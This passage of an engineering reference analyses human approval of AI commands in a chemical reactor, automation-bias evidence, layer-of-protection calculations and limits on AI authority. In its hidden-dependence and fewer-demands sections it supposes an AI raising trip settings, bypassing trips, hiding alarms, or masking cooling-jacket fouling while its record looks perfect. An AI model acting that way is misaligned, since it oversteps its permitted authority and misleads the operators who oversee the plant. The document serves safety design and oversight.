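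Being able to refuse a command is valuable when the plant is already safe. If the operator refuses a feed increase, the reactor stays at 80 °C and produces slightly less than it would have. But if the reactor has passed 90 °C and the operator refuses to let the AI halve the feed, the reactor stays on course for the trip.

Finally, a broker is accountable for the result and so has a reason to check. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability, along with the task and the interface, among the factors that seem to affect automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. But accountability can distort decisions. If managers investigate every approved command that goes wrong and never look at refusals, the operator can best avoid an investigation by refusing whenever in doubt, even when the plant needs the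 command. Managers can correct some of this by reviewing refusals too.

### What a broker can cost

The reactor's AI makes a proposal every five minutes, or 144 in a twelve-hour shift. If 1 in 100 is wrong, the operator sees one or two wrong proposals a shift. At 1 in 1,000, the operator sees one about every seven shifts and approves roughly a thousand correct ones in between, so approval can become a habit.

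Alberdi et al. (2009) dispute part of this account. They argue that "complacency" often seems to explain errors made with computer support, when the cause may be a more complex process of deciding under uncertainty. How operators use the computer's help depends on the case, their skills and the computer's design. It is reasonable to give weight to an adviser that is nearly always right, and doing so will sometimes lead a careful person to approve a wrong command. If that is the cause, telling operators to be more vigilant will help little, and showing them better evidence on the screen may help more.

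Operators also refuse correct commands or approve them too late. An AI may detect a pattern across forty measurements that no operator could see, and some of its most useful proposals will then look the strangest. Many decisions, such as a feed increase, lose little by waiting, but a jacket correction that comes a few minutes late can start the temperature swinging.

A faulty sensor can mislead both the AI and the operator who approves its commands. Suppose the reactor is at 84 °C but its thermometer reads 76 °C. The AI proposes less cooling, and the operator sees the same reading and has no reason to object. The company could show the reading from the safety trip's own thermometer next to the proposal, so that the operator can see that the two disagree. But software can make that comparison too, so this is a reason to use a second thermometer whether or not an operator approves each command.

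Requiring approval also affects who is blamed after an accident. The records will show that a named operator approved the command, even if that operator had twenty seconds to judge it and no way to check it. This can draw attention away from the people who chose the AI, the staffing and the displays. A company can make the responsibility fair by giving the operator enough time, independent information and the right to refuse without penalty. If it cannot provide these, its records should describe the command as automatic, whatever human oversight the law requires.

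### A test for approval

These arguments can be put into a single comparison. The model is this reference's own and does not come from a standard or a published study. It needs five quantities:

- *e* is the share of the AI's commands that are wrong
- *c* is the share of those wrong commands that the broker catches
- *W* is the harm that a wrong command does if it reaches the plant
- *m* is the share of right commands that the broker refuses or sends too late
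- *M* is the harm of missing a right command

Approval prevents an average harm of e·c·W per command and causes an average harm of (1 − e)·m·M. It therefore makes the plant safer when

e·c·W > (1 − e)·m·M.

With illustrative values of e = 0.01, W = 10, m = 0.05 and M = 1, the right side is 0.99 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.0495. If the broker catches 70% of wrong commands, the left side is 0.01 × 0.7 × 10 = 0.070, so approval helps. If the broker catches only 40%, the left side falls to 0.040 and approval does more harm than good. Approval breaks even when the broker catches 49.5% of wrong commands (*c* = 0.495).

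Of 1,000 commands, 10 are wrong and 990 are right. The better broker catches 7 of the wrong ones, which prevents 70 units of harm, but it also blocks or delays about 50 of the right ones, which causes 49.5 units of harm. The net gain is only 20.5 units because right commands far outnumber wrong ones.

Rearranging the inequality gives the accuracy that a broker needs:

c/m > (1 − e)·M / (e·W)

With these values the right side is 9.9, so the broker has to be about ten times as likely to stop a wrong command as a right one. A more cautious broker does not necessarily do better, because refusing more proposals raises *m* as well as *c*. A broker who refused everything would catch every error but also stop every right command, giving a ratio of 1.

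As the AI improves, the requirement becomes stricter. If *e* falls to 0.001 and nothing else changes, the ratio has to exceed 99.9. A broker who still blocks 5% of right commands cannot reach that ratio even by catching every wrong one. Approval could still be worthwhile if the remaining errors were much more harmful.

Shared sensors lower *c*. Suppose the broker catches 70% of wrong commands that have other causes, but only 10% of those that result from a false reading on the broker's own screen. If half of the AI's wrong commands come from such readings, then

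c = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4,

and the broker who helped in the first example now makes things worse. With these figures, approval stops paying once false readings cause about a third of the wrong commands.

The table applies the test to the example reactor. All the values are illustrative, with *e* at 0.01 throughout.

| Decision | c | W | m | M | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
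| Lower the jacket setpoint by 1 °C | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.050 | Hurts |
| Raise the feed by 2% | 0.7 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.005 | Helps |
| Halve the feed after the alarm | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.007 | 1.980 | Hurts |
| Restore the feed after a cut | 0.4 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.005 | Helps |

The jacket setpoint has a high *m* because approval often arrives after the temperature has started to swing. Cutting the feed wrongly loses some production, but failing to cut it when needed may lead to a trip or worse. Restoring the feed has a low *c* because the thermometer cannot detect unreacted liquid, but a wrong restart is so harmful that even a mediocre broker is worth having.

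The model leaves out the broker's wages and the attention that approvals take from other work. It also treats harm as an average, which suits frequent small losses better than a single explosion. Nobody can estimate *W* well for a command that could destroy the vessel, and a company should not accept that risk just because the average looks favourable. In most cases, though, the inequality at least shows which number the decision depends on.

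### How often people catch wrong advice

Most research on how people respond to wrong advice comes from medicine and simple laboratory tasks. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed earlier experiments and found that people check automation too little when they have several tasks at once and manual work competes for their attention. Both experts and beginners did this, and simple practice did not prevent it. A control-room operator watching a dozen loops works under these conditions.

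*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with a simulated process, which is closer to a real plant. Some participants had an aid that diagnosed faults correctly for several trials and then, without warning, either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Participants who lost the aid took longer and became somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. In a real plant, too, an operator will usually see the first wrong proposal after many correct ones.

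The most discouraging figures come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

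If 45.5% were the catch rate of a reactor's broker, it would fall just short of the break-even value of 49.5%. The comparison is rough because the radiologists misread some mammograms even without wrong advice, and because the experimenters made nearly a third of the later suggestions wrong, far more than any plant would tolerate.

Two experiments from 2026 seem more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts first estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the proportion was above 25%. In 29 others, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. Time pressure did not change how often they were misled, but it made the resulting errors larger.

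The second experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared members of the public with West Point cadets on an identification task. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The experiment also covered algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's good advice. But it tested only one form of automation bias, following wrong advice, so it could not show how often people would miss a problem because the AI had failed to mention it.

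The catch rate, *c*, has to be measured only on cases where the AI's advice was wrong. The pathologists' 7% comes from all 560 assessments, including many in which the AI was right, so it does not imply a catch rate of 93%. Part of the difference between the pathologists' and radiologists' results may also come from the pathologists having committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. A plant could copy this by asking the operator to choose a feed rate before showing the AI's proposal. That would take more time, and the studies differ in too many other ways to show that it would work.

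There is better evidence that expertise and a realistic task help reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the other nine used online workers with no stake in the answer, for example to judge whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, it was much weaker. A plant operator has more reason to check a command than someone paid by the task, because the operator will have to deal with the reactor if it overheats.

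A randomised trial in cardiology also supports using the broker. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. They usually noticed the fabrications, and they made fewer errors overall when they used the model in their assessments. Many of the fabrications were mild, such as an assumption about a patient's sex, which a doctor can check in the notes, but a reactor operator often has no equivalent record.

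Checking also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. A control screen that lets operators approve a command with one click but requires a written reason to refuse it would probably lower *c*. Adding an explanation to each proposal may not solve this, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

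### What the Torino experiment measured

The inequality also depends on how often people fail to carry out correct advice. The control-room study that Abbas and colleagues ran with the Politecnico di Torino shows what happens to good advice when a busy person has to carry it out. The experimenters treated the AI's recommended values as ideal and never made them wrong on purpose, so the results contain no information about *c*.

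In one scenario, a failed temperature control set off a flood of alarms. The operator had to send for a field technician and meanwhile keep the reactor from overheating, while the recommended cooling value kept changing. Participants with AI support followed the advice less accurately in this scenario than in the simpler ones, and reported a heavier workload. Recovery was slower when participants strayed further from the recommended values. In the inequality, *m* rose when *M* was also high.

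Eye-tracking showed that some participants looked almost only at the AI's suggestions, some looked almost only at the written procedures, and some compared the two. Those with more industry experience tended to prefer the procedures. One of them recovered more slowly and ended with worse consequences than a participant who followed the AI, but a comparison of two people proves little. Slow checking would help only if the AI were sometimes wrong, which it never was in this study.

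Participants with the AI had lower awareness scores, but the study's abstract and conclusion report an increase. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a larger experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant, with 92 people in four groups. Like the Torino study, it relied mainly on students, and the average age was 25. Experienced operators might follow correct advice more precisely or reject it more often.

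A company therefore has to measure *c* for its own operators, which it could do by inserting deliberately wrong proposals into simulator sessions and counting how many they catch. A small trial gives an imprecise estimate. If operators catch 14 of 20, the estimate is 0.7, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.85 and includes the break-even value in the example. If they catch 70 of 100, the interval narrows to about 0.60 to 0.78. Even the larger trial could overstate *c*, because operators who expect planted errors will look harder than they would on an ordinary night shift.

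### Approval or a chance to veto

Approval before action is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and a veto during a waiting period is level 6. If the operator reads every proposal in time and judges it equally well either way, the two arrangements stop the same commands. If nobody answers a proposal, the system does not act on it at level 5 but does at level 6, once the waiting period ends.

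Suppose the broker in the first example, with *c* at 0.7 and *m* at 0.05, fails to answer 40 of every 1,000 proposals. On average, 39.6 of those are right and 0.4 are wrong. None of the 40 run if each command needs approval. Under a veto rule they all run, which avoids 39.6 units of harm from missed commands and causes 4 units from wrong ones, for a net reduction of 35.6 units.

For any unanswered proposal, sending it is better than holding it when

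(1 − e)·M > e·W.

The company has to decide whether the plant would be better off with an unread command from this AI or with no command. For halving the feed, the values in the reactor table give 9.9 against 0.01, so the command should go ahead. For restoring the feed, they give 0.099 against 1, so the command should wait for approval. For the 2% feed increase, they give 0.099 against 0.1, which is too close to decide using invented numbers, so a cautious company would require approval.

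A veto has two disadvantages that this calculation leaves out. The waiting period delays every correct command, even if nobody objects. If the reactor warms at 2.5 °C a minute, a feed cut sent at the alarm takes effect with 2 minutes to spare, and a two-minute veto period would use up that margin. A veto also requires the broker to act to stop a wrong command, whereas under approval an uncertain broker can wait. The labelling experiment suggests that people correct fewer errors when correction takes effort, although it did not compare approval with a veto.

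Abbas and colleagues propose that an overloaded operator instead confirm once that the AI may take over the recovery, after which the AI sends the individual commands. The AI can then make each correction without waiting for approval, and the operator has to judge whether it has identified the right fault, which may be easier. But one mistaken approval can release a whole series of wrong commands.

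### Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX

In two well-known accidents, people and automation were in conflict. Neither involved an AI or a command broker in the strict sense, and accidents are a biased sample because few people hear about the times when an operator's intervention worked. The two cases show how approval could fail or succeed, but they cannot be used to estimate *c* and *m*.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

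About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. They had learned in training not to let it fill completely, because they could then lose control of the pressure. Within a few minutes they had shut down one pump and reduced the flow from another. But the reactor was losing water, and no instrument measured the level above the core directly. About half of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

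The operators had refused a right command, and *M* was vastly greater than *W*, because too much water could have damaged equipment, while too little destroyed the reactor. The automatic system had started the pumps because the pressure was low. The operators had more information than it did, but the extra information misled them. A broker with the same panel and training would very probably have made the same choice. But people eventually stopped the leak. More than two hours after the accident began, a recently arrived supervisor suspected the relief valve, and the operators closed a second valve behind it, which the automatic system had no command to do.

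The automation on the Boeing 737 MAX acted wrongly in two crashes that killed 346 people. One was a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and the other an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. In both crashes, the sensor in use gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

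In these accidents, when the pilots used the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS stopped, waited five seconds and acted again if the reading was still high. Wen cites this as a case in which automation treats a person's correction as an error and carries on with its fixed program, but the logic was cruder than that, because the software had no means of estimating whether the pilots were right. The Lion Air captain countered it more than twenty times. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the motor that MCAS was using, but at their speed they could not move the tail surface back by hand, and when they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

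These crews kept pulling the nose up, so they recognised that it should not be going down. If MCAS had needed their approval before each movement, they might well have refused. This is a reason to prefer approval over intervention afterwards, because by the time the pilots could respond, the command had already made the aircraft harder to control. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, cut the power to the motor and landed safely. Boeing had counted on crews to respond this way quickly, but two of the three did not manage it.

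Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the false reading without any help from the pilots. Boeing's redesigned MCAS makes that comparison and does not act when the sensors disagree by more than a set amount. It also pushes the nose down only once each time the angle rises too far, and always leaves the pilots able to pull it back up with the control column.

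## Which protections must not depend on the AI

A plant that lets an AI act without a command broker may lose a safeguard. Many plants count on an operator to respond to an alarm if the controls fail, and they lose that protection if an AI takes over both the control and the response. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates how often a particular accident would happen despite the plant's safeguards, shows how much difference this makes.

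### How the calculation works

LOPA takes one accident sequence at a time. Engineers identify the failure that starts the sequence, called the initiating event, and estimate how many times a year it happens. They then list the protection layers, which are safeguards that can each stop the sequence independently of the others. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. Multiplying the initiating event's frequency by all these probabilities gives the expected number of accidents a year from that sequence.

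The company compares the result with a target, which is stricter for worse accidents. If the existing layers don't meet the target, engineers often add a safety trip reliable enough to make up the difference, as *Cyber LOPA* (2020) explains.

Suppose the example reactor also has a relief valve, which opens by itself if the pressure gets too high. The initiating event is a control failure that leaves the cooling valve too far closed. All the figures are illustrative:

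- the control failure happens 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years
- the operator fails to respond correctly to the alarm 1 time in 10
- the safety trip fails 1 time in 100
- the relief valve fails 1 time in 100

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

The vessel would burst once in a million years on average, which meets the company's target.

The operator earns credit here because this fault develops slowly. If the reactor warms at a steady 0.3 °C a minute, it takes about 33 minutes to get from the alarm to the trip, or 24 if the rate starts there and doubles with every 10 °C. A complete loss of cooling water is a separate sequence. It warms the reactor by 1 °C a minute or more, which leaves the operator too little time to earn any credit, so giving the alarm response to an AI would not change the result for that sequence.

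Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. In 1,000 control failures, the operator would miss about 100 alarms, and the trip would fail in about one of those cases. But if whatever stopped the operator from responding also disabled the trip, the trip would fail in all 100.

Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, treat layers as independent if no single failure can disable two or more of them. They apply this test to the whole of each layer, including any bypasses and the small pipes that connect an instrument to the process. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* adds that a layer must be able to stop the accident, be kept in working order and be proven as reliable as the calculation assumes.

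### Why control and alarms earn only a factor of ten

The second edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2016) limits the credit for a protection layer in the basic control system to a tenfold risk reduction, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.1. A company that claims more must design and manage the control system to the standard's requirements for safety systems. The first edition (IEC, 2003) set the same limit.

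Ordinary control systems also have weaknesses that a spare controller does not remove. The host of the Kenexis podcast pointed out that a typical backup controller takes over only when the system detects a fault in the main one, so it stays idle if the fault goes undetected.

IEC 61511 also limits how many layers can run through an ordinary control system. The company can claim only one such layer if a control failure starts the sequence, or two if something else does, such as a broken pump. In the podcast's analysis, two layers that share only a central processor can together reduce risk a hundredfold, but adding a third cannot make that a thousandfold because a processor failure would disable all three.

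An alarm usually passes through the control system too, so the reactor's alarm counts as the one control-system layer allowed after a control failure. The alarm needs its own thermometer and its own connection to the control system. Otherwise, the fault that gave the controller a false reading could also stop the alarm from sounding.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets the limit for alarms at the same factor of ten. Beyond that, HSE treats the alarm and the operator's response as a safety instrumented system, the standard's term for a safety trip and its equipment. The failure probability must then cover the sensor, the alarm, the person and the valve. If the equipment fails 4 times in 100, the operator can fail only about 6 times in 100 before the combined probability exceeds 0.1.

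The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, permits companies to count a human response in its 2001 and 2015 guidelines. Bridges and colleagues draw their criteria from the 2015 book but add a screening test from material that the Center cut before publication. Under that test, a company can use 0.1 without further calculation if

- the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act
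- written instructions say when to respond and how
- the response does not involve several people
- the operator can see whether the action is working

A company should therefore cite this test as Bridges and colleagues' advice. At 0.3 °C a minute, the reactor's operator has enough time to pass the test, but the company would still have to meet the other conditions.

### The reactor without its operator

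Suppose an AI chooses the reactor's setpoints and also responds to the alarm. If it misjudges the state of the reactor and provides too little cooling, the plant relies on the same AI to recognise and correct the problem when the temperature reaches 90 °C.

Bridges and colleagues do not allow credit for an operator who is supposed to correct their own error, because the fatigue, distraction or faulty instructions that caused it may still be present. The same reasoning applies to an AI. It may recover, but the calculation cannot assume that it will, so its failure probability as a layer has to be 1:

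0.1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

The expected frequency is now one accident in 100,000 years, ten times the target. This assumes that the AI and the conventional controls below it together fail as often as the old controls did. If the AI's errors add to the old failures, the frequency is higher.

The company could restore the missing factor by making a person responsible for responding to the alarm again. For this to work, the alarm must reach the operator without passing through the AI, and the operator must be able to cut the feed even if the AI is still issuing commands. By default, IEC 61511 requires a manual means of activating the trip's valves that does not depend on the trip's own computer, such as an emergency stop button. That gives the operator a separate way to act, although using it causes a shutdown.

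Operators also have to stay in practice. Bridges and colleagues want companies to keep drill records that show statistically that operators can respond in time, or to validate this another way. If 29 independent drills produce no failures, the company can be 95% confident that operators fail at most 1 time in 10 under the drill conditions.

The fixed rule that halves the feed at 90 °C could replace the person. The Kenexis podcast describes a similar rule on industrial heaters, which turns the flame down to a minimum if the flow through the tubes drops, while a separate trip can put it out. The company could claim that the reactor's rule reduces risk by a factor of ten if the rule had its own thermometer and its own means of reducing the feed. It could not claim credit for the alarm as well if both ran through the control system.

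A better trip would also meet the target. IEC 61511 sorts trips into safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers risk reduction factors above 10 and up to 100, and level 2 covers those above 100 and up to 1,000. The reactor's trip is at the top of level 1, so a trip that also made up for the operator would have to be at the top of level 2. That might require several thermometers, a second shut-off valve and more frequent tests. The better trip would also help when the reactor warms too fast for an operator to respond.

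Finally, the company could reduce the hazard by diluting the feed with solvent. With enough solvent, even a complete reaction without cooling might not heat the liquid to 120 °C. The sequence then could not end in a runaway, whatever the AI did. However, the plant would produce less, and it would have to store the solvent and separate it from the product.

| Arrangement | Control failures a year | Alarm response | Trip | Relief valve | Accident frequency |
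|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controls and an independent operator | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| AI controls and responds to the alarm | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 years |
| AI controls, independent operator responds | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| AI controls, independent fixed rule halves the feed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
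| AI controls and responds, better trip | 0.1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| Feed too dilute for a runaway | 0.1 | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | This accident cannot happen |

Diluting the feed is the strongest repair where the process allows it, because it does not rely on anything working in an emergency. Where the process does not allow it, the fixed rule is probably the cheapest option to try first. Keeping an operator makes sense if the plant needs someone in the control room anyway and the fault leaves enough time for that person to act.

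### Cause, safeguard or both

Process Improvement Institute notes that a person can either cause an accident sequence or help to stop one. An AI can also do either, depending on what started the sequence. If the AI raises the feed when the reactor has no spare cooling capacity, its command is the initiating event. If a cooling pump breaks down and the AI cuts the feed, the AI is acting as a protection layer. It could then be credited with reducing the risk by a factor of up to ten, provided it keeps working after the pump failure and can detect what has happened. If the AI itself caused the overheating, it gets no credit as a layer for correcting it.

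A company can make this mistake without noticing, because two teams may each make a reasonable claim. The control engineers expect the AI to make fewer errors than the old controls, so they lower the initiating frequency from 0.1 to 0.01 a year. The safety engineers see that the AI also responds to the alarm and give it a failure probability of 0.1. Their combined result is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

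or one accident in ten million years. If the AI in fact fails as often as the old controls, and each failure also spoils its response to the alarm, the true frequency is one in 100,000 years. The calculation is wrong by a factor of 100 because both teams took credit for the same AI working properly.

Dividing the AI into a "control agent" and a "safety agent" does not by itself make the safety agent an independent protection. The two could fail together if they use the same model, measurements and computer.

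### Hidden dependence

Layers can look separate and still share a cause of failure. Let *b* be the share of control failures that also disable a particular layer, and let *p* be that layer's failure probability in all other cases. After a control failure, the layer then fails with probability

b + (1 − b)p.

If 5% of control failures also disable the reactor's trip, the trip's failure probability rises from 0.01 to 0.0595, and accidents become about six times as frequent. If the same 5% disabled the operator's response instead, its failure probability would rise from 0.1 to 0.145, an increase of only 45%. A shared cause raises the failure probability of the most reliable layer by the largest factor, so the trip needs the strictest separation from the control system.

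Shared sensors are the simplest case. If the AI and the trip use one thermometer and it sticks at 80 °C, the AI can let the reactor overheat while the trip stays inactive. IEC 61511 forbids such sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Even separate thermometers can fail together if the same deposit coats both or the same technician miscalibrates both.

Protection layers with separate sensors can still share a network. If the AI's commands, the alarm display and the operator's controls all use one network, a network failure may hide the alarm and prevent the operator from acting. IEC 61511's list of possible sources of shared failure includes networks, operator displays and the tools engineers use to bypass a trip.

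Two AI systems trained on the same data can also miss the same faults. Suppose a company buys a second AI to watch the controller and warn the operator, and trains both on the same five years of plant records. If the cooling never failed during a start-up in those years, neither system has learned what that looks like, and the monitor may treat the controller's mistake as normal. Running the two systems on separate computers would not prevent this. A monitor based on a heat balance, which compares the heat entering and leaving the reactor, would at least have different weaknesses.

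An advisory AI can weaken the operator's layer too, because the operator may accept its misdiagnosis. The operator depends on the AI even more if it also decides which alarms to show. Hiding minor alarms during an alarm flood could give the operator time to think, but an AI that has misjudged the reactor's state may hide the alarm that would have exposed its mistake. An alarm that counts as a protection layer should therefore have a setting and priority that the AI cannot change.

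The most dangerous connection is one that lets the AI alter the trip. If the AI raised the trip setting from 100 to 115 °C to avoid unnecessary shutdowns, a reactor warming at 2.5 °C a minute would reach the hazard 2 minutes after the trip instead of 8. The reactor's lag after a feed cut is also 2 minutes, so no margin would remain, even if the trip passed every equipment test.

A bypass switches off part of a trip so that technicians can test or repair it while the plant runs. If the AI controlled the reactor, responded to the alarm and could also bypass the trip, the relief valve would be the only protection certain to remain. In the worst case, where every control failure also led to a bypass, the reactor would burst once in 1,000 years.

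Koelemij (2026), in *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety*, argues that an autonomous system should never be "both optimizer and protector". He would bar AI from changing shutdown logic or trip settings, and from suppressing or bypassing safety functions. His essay, which offers no failure data, also considers an attacker who manipulates the AI into making small changes to setpoints, alarm priorities and maintenance dates. Each change might look reasonable, but together they could use up the plant's safety margin. A rule inside the AI would not be enough to prevent this, because the same attack might change the rule. Trip settings and bypasses need protection that works even if the AI sends a forbidden command.

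A relief valve has no software to attack, but an AI can still make it inadequate. Engineers size the valve for a certain rate of gas production. If the AI runs the reactor with a higher feed rate or a more concentrated mixture to increase profit, a runaway reaction could produce gas faster than the valve can release it. The company would have to recheck the valve before allowing the AI to run the reactor that way.

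### An attempt to measure people and AI together

Besides comparing people with automatic systems, Wen tries to calculate the risk when the two work together. Wen defines AI broadly enough to include ordinary automatic controls, alarms and safety trips, which the paper groups as "Type A". Type B covers controllers that learn from data, and Type C covers future systems that understand people and collaborate with them. The calculations cover only Type A, and Wen acknowledges that the paper does not explore controllers based on machine learning, so its results cannot show whether a learned controller is safe.

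Wen's example is a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could burst if the pressure rises too high. The LOPA calculation uses failure probabilities of 0.01 for the control system, 0.1 for the operator's intervention, 0.01 for the safety trip and 0.01 for a manual shutdown. Their product is 1 in 10 million.

This figure has no time unit because Wen assumes that some deviation is always present and sets its frequency at 100%. Wen also credits the control system with ten times the risk reduction that IEC 61511 allows for an ordinary one, and counts people twice, once for intervening and once for shutting the plant down. If the same operator does both, the second action is not an independent layer. With a failure probability of 0.1 for the control system and the operator counted once, the result is 1 in 10,000, a thousand times higher.

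Wen also uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. This suits the problem better than simple multiplication because it can represent causes that layers share. The network includes sensor faults, power failures, model uncertainty, and human factors such as fatigue, noise and time pressure. The resulting accident probability is between 7.6 and 110 in a million, about a fourteenfold range.

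The inputs are less reliable than the method. The equipment figures come from an offshore reliability handbook and expert judgement, and the human error figures come from a database of nuclear operators' performance in simulators. Nobody took measurements from the particular plant or its staff. Wen concedes that some probabilities are based on judgement and that the ranges are suitable only for comparisons.

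Even the comparison has a serious problem. Wen sets these results against an earlier analysis of the same vessel without human intervention, which gave a yearly failure probability of 0.000815, and concludes that people do much to compensate for AI failures. But the component values behind that figure appear to be the chances of surviving a year, although the table labels them as chances of failure. A pressure sensor that fails 500 times per million hours has a chance of lasting a year of

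e^(−0.0005 × 8,760) ≈ 0.0125,

and the table gives exactly this as its failure probability. The control valve has the highest failure rate in the table but the lowest stated chance of failing. Adding the table's values for the control components, doing the same for the shutdown components and multiplying the two sums reproduces the 0.000815. The baseline is therefore wrong, and the comparison cannot show how much people contribute.

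Wen gives a more useful description of how people and automation work together. A person usually steps in after the automatic system has failed, so the human response depends on that failure and on the information still available afterward. Adding more human actions to the calculation does not necessarily add protection.

### Fewer demands on the trip

Supporters of AI control can object that these calculations mostly cover what happens after a failure. Rockwell Automation, which sells control systems, makes the general point that operators and safety systems have to step in less often when the basic control system is sound. If an AI keeps the reactor further from its limits, the trip is needed less often and has fewer chances to fail. Each avoided shutdown also avoids a restart, during which unreacted liquid could release heat.

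The objection is arithmetically correct. If an AI really reduced control failures from 0.1 to 0.01 a year, that would make up for losing the operator, and the reactor would again burst only once in a million years.

IEC 61511 does not allow a company to claim all of this. The company may not assume that a control system starts dangerous sequences less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year. The example reactor's figure of 0.1 a year is already close to that limit, so the company could claim almost no credit for even an excellent AI. A plant with poor controls could gain more. If control failures had been starting one dangerous sequence a year, an AI might justify reducing the figure to 0.09. With an independent operator, the trip and the relief valve, the accident frequency would then be 0.9 per million years, just within the target. Without the operator, it would be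 9 per million years.

*OperAItor* offers some evidence that AI can prevent shutdowns. In its simulated plant, which has 11 safety functions, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop when no agent intervened. The number fell to between 5 and 8 with agents based on three of the four language models tested and a check on each proposed action. Results for the smallest model depended heavily on the kind of check. The plant stopped in 13 scenarios when the only check was whether a command could run, 7 when fixed rules were used, and 15 when another language model judged the proposals.

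These results do not give a demand rate for a real trip, because the count of stops includes runs that ended when the simulation failed numerically. Every scenario also began with a fault, so the experiment could not show how often an agent would disturb a healthy plant. In four cases where the condenser lost cooling, no single action evaluated could save the plant.

An AI can also reduce demands for a while by hiding a growing problem. As deposits build up in the reactor's cooling jacket, the AI could keep the temperature at 80 °C by opening the cooling valve further. The record would look perfect until the valve was fully open, and the reactor would then have no spare cooling for the next disturbance. An AI that runs the reactor closer to 90 °C to earn more money might increase both production and demands.

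To earn credit, a company would need counts from the plant itself, or from very similar ones, before and after the AI took over. It should record each time the temperature passes 90 or 100 °C, what caused it, whether the AI was in control and how much cooling was left. It should also count how often operators switched the AI off before a demand occurred. Otherwise the AI could appear safe because people took over whenever conditions became difficult. Rare events take many years to measure. A company would need 30 reactor-years without a demand to support a rate below 0.1 demands a year with 95% confidence.

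The same records can show much sooner that an assumption is wrong. IEC 61511 requires the company to write down the demand rate it assumes for each trip. If an assumed rate of 0.1 a year were correct, the chance of the trip having to act two or more times in the AI's first year would be only about 1 in 200. If that happens, the company should put the AI back into advisory mode until it has found the cause.

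## Limiting what the AI can command

A company can set an authority limit, which is a bound, enforced outside the AI, on what the AI can command and how fast. The limit makes it harder for the AI to bring the plant near a safety trip, which acts only after control has failed. Engineers can't test a learned controller in every situation it might meet, so they put something simpler between the AI and the plant and test that instead.

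Aerospace engineers call this approach run time assurance. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe a mechanism that receives the system's state and the main controller's desired command. It passes that command on unless it would be unsafe, in which case it sends a different one. The mechanism has to keep the system safe whatever the main controller does, so engineers need not verify the mechanism again each time somebody retrains the AI. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

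Four designs could limit what the AI can command in a process plant. The first caps the AI's adjustments, the second switches to another controller, the third slightly alters unsafe commands, and the fourth checks each command in advance.

### A fixed band around a conventional command

Schöning and colleagues propose that a conventional controller set the command and the AI fine-tune it within fixed boundaries. The inputs are the conventional command *b*, the AI's adjustment *a* and a limit *L*. The software trims the adjustment if it exceeds the limit, adds it to the conventional command and sends the sum to the plant:

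command = b + max(−L, min(a, L))

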